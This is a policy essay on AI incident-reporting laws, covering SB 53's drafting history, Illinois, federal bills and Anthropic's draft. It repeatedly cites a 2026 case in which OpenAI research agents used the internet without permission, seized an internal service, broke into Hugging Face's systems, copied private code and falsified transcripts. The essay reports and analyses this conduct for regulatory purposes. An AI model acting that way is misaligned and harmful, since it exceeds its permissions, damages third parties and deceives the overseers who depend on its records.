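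On 16 September 2026, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups, including Consumer Reports and Encode AI, wrote to Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They thought companies had shown they could not be trusted to write their own standards.

The most serious objection to waiting is that a single catastrophe might leave no time to learn from reports. A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose a government could pass a binding rule today that would prevent a share a of catastrophic risk. Or it could collect reports for D years and then pass a better rule that would prevent a larger share, b. If the risk is the same every year and the government cares about the next T years, waiting prevents more risk only if:

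b × (T − D) > a × T

With a two-year wait and a ten-year horizon, the later rule would have to be more than 25% more effective than the early one to justify the wait. Reports might well improve it that much. With a four-year horizon, it would have to be more than twice as effective, which is impossible if the early rule already prevents more than half the risk. People who expect AI to automate AI research within a few years are in effect using a short horizon, because they doubt that a rule passed after that would help much.

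The model leaves out the damage that a badly written early rule could do, and if the risk is growing, a delay now does less harm than in the model. It also assumes that the government must choose between a binding rule and a reporting duty. A legislature could pass a modest version of the first together with the second, then use the reports to improve the rule. The evidence dilemma is a stronger reason to make early rules easy to revise than to have none.

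### Burden, conflicting rules, leaks and the wrong risks

Some critics think even a reporting duty is too burdensome. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53, according to the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The burden depends mainly on which events companies must report. A duty to report every anomaly could produce thousands of reports from one company, but SB 53 requires four pieces of information about rare events. That is a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and probably manageable for the smaller frontier developers that must also report.

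Companies also object to following a different law in each state. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, says his federal bill would prevent such a "patchwork". Different deadlines are easy to deal with, because a company that reports to New York within 72 hours can send the same report to California before its 15-day deadline. It is harder to deal with different definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares laws up to June 2026, found that states and countries still disagree on key terms and on whom to cover.

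California and New York have reduced the problem by sharing a definition of a critical safety incident. California can also accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Congress could therefore give companies one form and one deadline without stopping states from adding other duties.

The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss, since an incident report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests. It also lets developers redact the documents they must publish, where the redacted passages would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Developers must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. The remaining danger is that someone steals reports from the state, which is a good reason to collect fewer technical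 details but not to abandon reporting.

Legislators may also write rules for the wrong risks. SB 53's main categories concern mass casualties, billion-dollar losses and injuries, but the incidents involving AI agents in 2026 were mostly computer break-ins that injured nobody. Detailed safety requirements written in 2024 might have fit those incidents just as poorly, which favours reporting as a first step. But reports can reveal unexpected risks only if the reporting trigger is broad enough to include them.

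Later rules may not be better targeted. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, released in March 2026, would require audits of high-risk AI systems for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Such audits would not have found OpenAI's agents on a forbidden message board.

### How SB 1047 became SB 53

SB 1047 would have required much more than reports. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut their models down, undergo outside audits, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A new state board would have overseen them. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom in August 2024 that the dangers were "hypothetical". He vetoed the bill the next month, saying the state could not wait for a catastrophe but its rules should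 rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI.

Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began as a measure on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the state Senate approved it 37–0. He added the reporting duties after that vote, in July 2025, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, so the unanimous vote is not evidence that reporting was easy to pass.

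On 16 July the Assembly committee considered amendments to add yearly audits starting in 2030, which would give an auditing industry time to grow. The committee passed the bill 10–0. By September, legislators had removed the audits to address opponents' concerns, and had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the trigger. The table uses the committee's two analyses to compare the July text and its proposed amendments with the final terms.

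| Provision | July 2025 | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered model weights | Reportable without any injury | Reportable only if death or injury results |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable unless a test was designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
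| Source of a catastrophe | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |

The July wording would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's production systems and copied its private code, which looks like damage to property rights. The agents' falsified transcripts would also have come closer to meeting the deception clause, because OpenAI could not have argued that the transcripts did not increase catastrophic risk.

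California was trying to gather evidence before it adopted binding rules, but legislators removed the clauses most likely to have produced evidence during the law's first major test. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that they weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. It is unclear whether the bill had to be weakened to become law. Anthropic supported it, and a committee had approved a version that called for audits. But Newsom had already vetoed one bill that required audits, and he might have vetoed another.

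### Whether a second step followed

Illinois offers the best evidence that a reporting law can lead to a stronger one. Singer and colleagues credit California's SB 53 with inspiring the Illinois framework, and according to Tam, the Illinois law requires annual independent audits from 2028.

However, Illinois legislators had California's text to work from but no body of incident reports. In early June 2026, the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was already counting Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). California's SB 53 had then been in force for five months, and the Hugging Face breach happened a month later. Carnegie argues that evidence from reports will improve later laws, but nobody has yet shown that it did so in Illinois.

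Copying can also weaken a law. When New York's legislature replaced much of its text with California's, it dropped the provision on distilled models and adopted California's narrow definition of an incident.

On 22 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor their models during training and testing for attempts to get past other organisations' security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says that OpenAI had opposed the law. Diario TI is more cautious, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom complained about fragmented state rules but did not name the bill. OpenAI made the request nine days before the Legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, and the law's definition of an incident does not appear to have changed since.

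In 2025, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a separate bill, AB 1405, which proposed a state register of AI auditors. A register would make it easier to find auditors and complain about them, but SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire one. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

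Politicians responded to the summer's incidents, but not because of mandatory reporting. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents, cited the Hugging Face breach when they announced the bill in September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). They knew about the breach because Hugging Face and OpenAI had made it public, and no American law had required OpenAI to report it. A resignation at Anthropic and calls by AI executives for a slowdown added to the pressure on politicians.

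It also matters that these disclosures were public. Voters and most legislators would never have seen a confidential report to Cal OES, and a line in an annual summary would probably have caused much less alarm. Confidential reports may help officials write better rules, but a legislature may not act on them without public pressure.

The federal reporting duty of 2023 shows that a first step may not lead to further ones. President Trump revoked the order behind it after 15 months, before the Commerce Department had finished its permanent rule. A statute is harder to undo, but Congress can override state statutes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach a similar measure to a defence bill also failed, Tech Times reports.

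Starting with a weaker law may have delayed AI policy in California. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by roughly two years, though this is one person's estimate about a law that never took effect. Two members of Congress who opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said after the breach that they did not regret doing so. Khanna thinks a federal institute should regulate reinforcement learning instead.

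### What would bind a developer

Legislators who want to go beyond reporting can require audits, license models, impose a duty of care or let officials halt a model. Reports would help with all of these measures, but some of the measures would do more than others to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

**Audits** let an outsider look for problems that a developer has missed or hidden. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Such an auditor might have noticed agents using the internet without permission in May. But many proposals, including the one California dropped, have auditors check whether a company follows its own safety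 plan. If the plan doesn't cover agents' internet access, the company can pass the audit even though its agents are using the internet without permission.

**Licensing** requires a developer to get approval before it acts. The closest bill to this in Congress is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, written by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would require developers of models above 10^26 operations to submit them for testing by the Energy Department before release, with daily fines for those that refuse, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Approval tied to release could keep a dangerous product off the market, but it would not have stopped the research model that did most of the hacking during a test, because OpenAI never planned to release that model.

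**A duty of care** requires a company to take reasonable precautions and leaves officials or courts to decide whether it did. In September 2026, senators discussed a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof from developers and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable. Incident reports could help answer that. If they showed that several companies lacked the same precaution before similar escapes, it would be hard to dismiss that precaution as excessive.

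**A power to halt a model** works fastest, but officials must first know that the model is dangerous. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach a week after the breach ended, so an order issued that day could only have prevented a repeat. An order in early July, when agents took control of an internal OpenAI service, might have prevented the breach. To issue it, officials would have needed a report of an event that harmed nobody outside the company.

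The federal government has already interrupted access to frontier models without a law designed for that purpose. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of American export controls and restored it on 1 July. Export controls are an awkward tool for this, as the Defense Production Act was for reporting, because Congress wrote both for other problems.

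Other lawmakers want to go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill to ban "superintelligence" permanently, according to WLRN.

### Reporting in the federal bills

No federal bill had made incident reporting mandatory by late November 2026. The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. They had published the underlying draft on 4 June, so the bill did not begin as a response to OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

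Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The penalty could reach $1 million a day for each violation. In the earlier example, a fine had to exceed $40 million before reporting became cheaper than concealment. A FRONTIER Act fine at the maximum daily rate would exceed that amount after 41 days without a report, while California's fine for a single violation never would.

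The bill would add outside assessments of the largest developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. But it would also override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to FAI, a think tank. If Congress passed that version, it could prevent states from taking further steps, such as California widening its own reporting trigger after the next breach.

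Anthropic has privately circulated a rival draft, which may follow the framework it published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that framework would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover big-spending laboratories without sales, which California's revenue test misses.

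Under the draft, developers would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered evaluators would assess each company and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Officials would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could do so.

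Under Anthropic's draft, the judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. These figures closely match those in California's SB 53, where they help determine what a company must disclose. In the draft they would determine when the government may stop a model, so a threshold that would only delay a report under one law could prevent any intervention under the other.

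Anthropic has moved a long way towards supporting binding rules. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a federal transparency standard, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. That September the company backed SB 53 as a starting point for national rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Its 2026 draft adds evaluators and court-ordered suspensions. This somewhat supports the idea that transparency leads to stronger measures, but the company's models had also become more capable and caused incidents of their own, which may also explain the shift.

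Anthropic also has an interest in how the draft limits officials, since the government forced it to suspend two models in June. The draft would override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so its two positions are consistent only if the draft would be such a law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

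| Proposal | What developers would report or hand over | Strongest power | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incidents, to the Commerce Department | The commerce secretary can suspend a model | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan; BillTrack50 |
| Anthropic's draft | Critical safety incidents, to the Commerce Department | A judge can suspend a model at the department's request | Private draft | CNA; Baker Botts |
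| Senate talks led by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Proof of reasonable precautions, on request | Government auditors, and possibly court orders to block a model | Not passed; terms under negotiation in September | Reuters |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Code, data and model weights, on request | No release without taking part in federal testing | Not passed | Biometric Update |

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Politico reporting summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would widen incident reporting, add audits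 of AI systems that help build their successors, and override only state laws that are less strict.

That version would remove much of the danger that a federal law becomes a ceiling. It may be harder to enact, because President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027.
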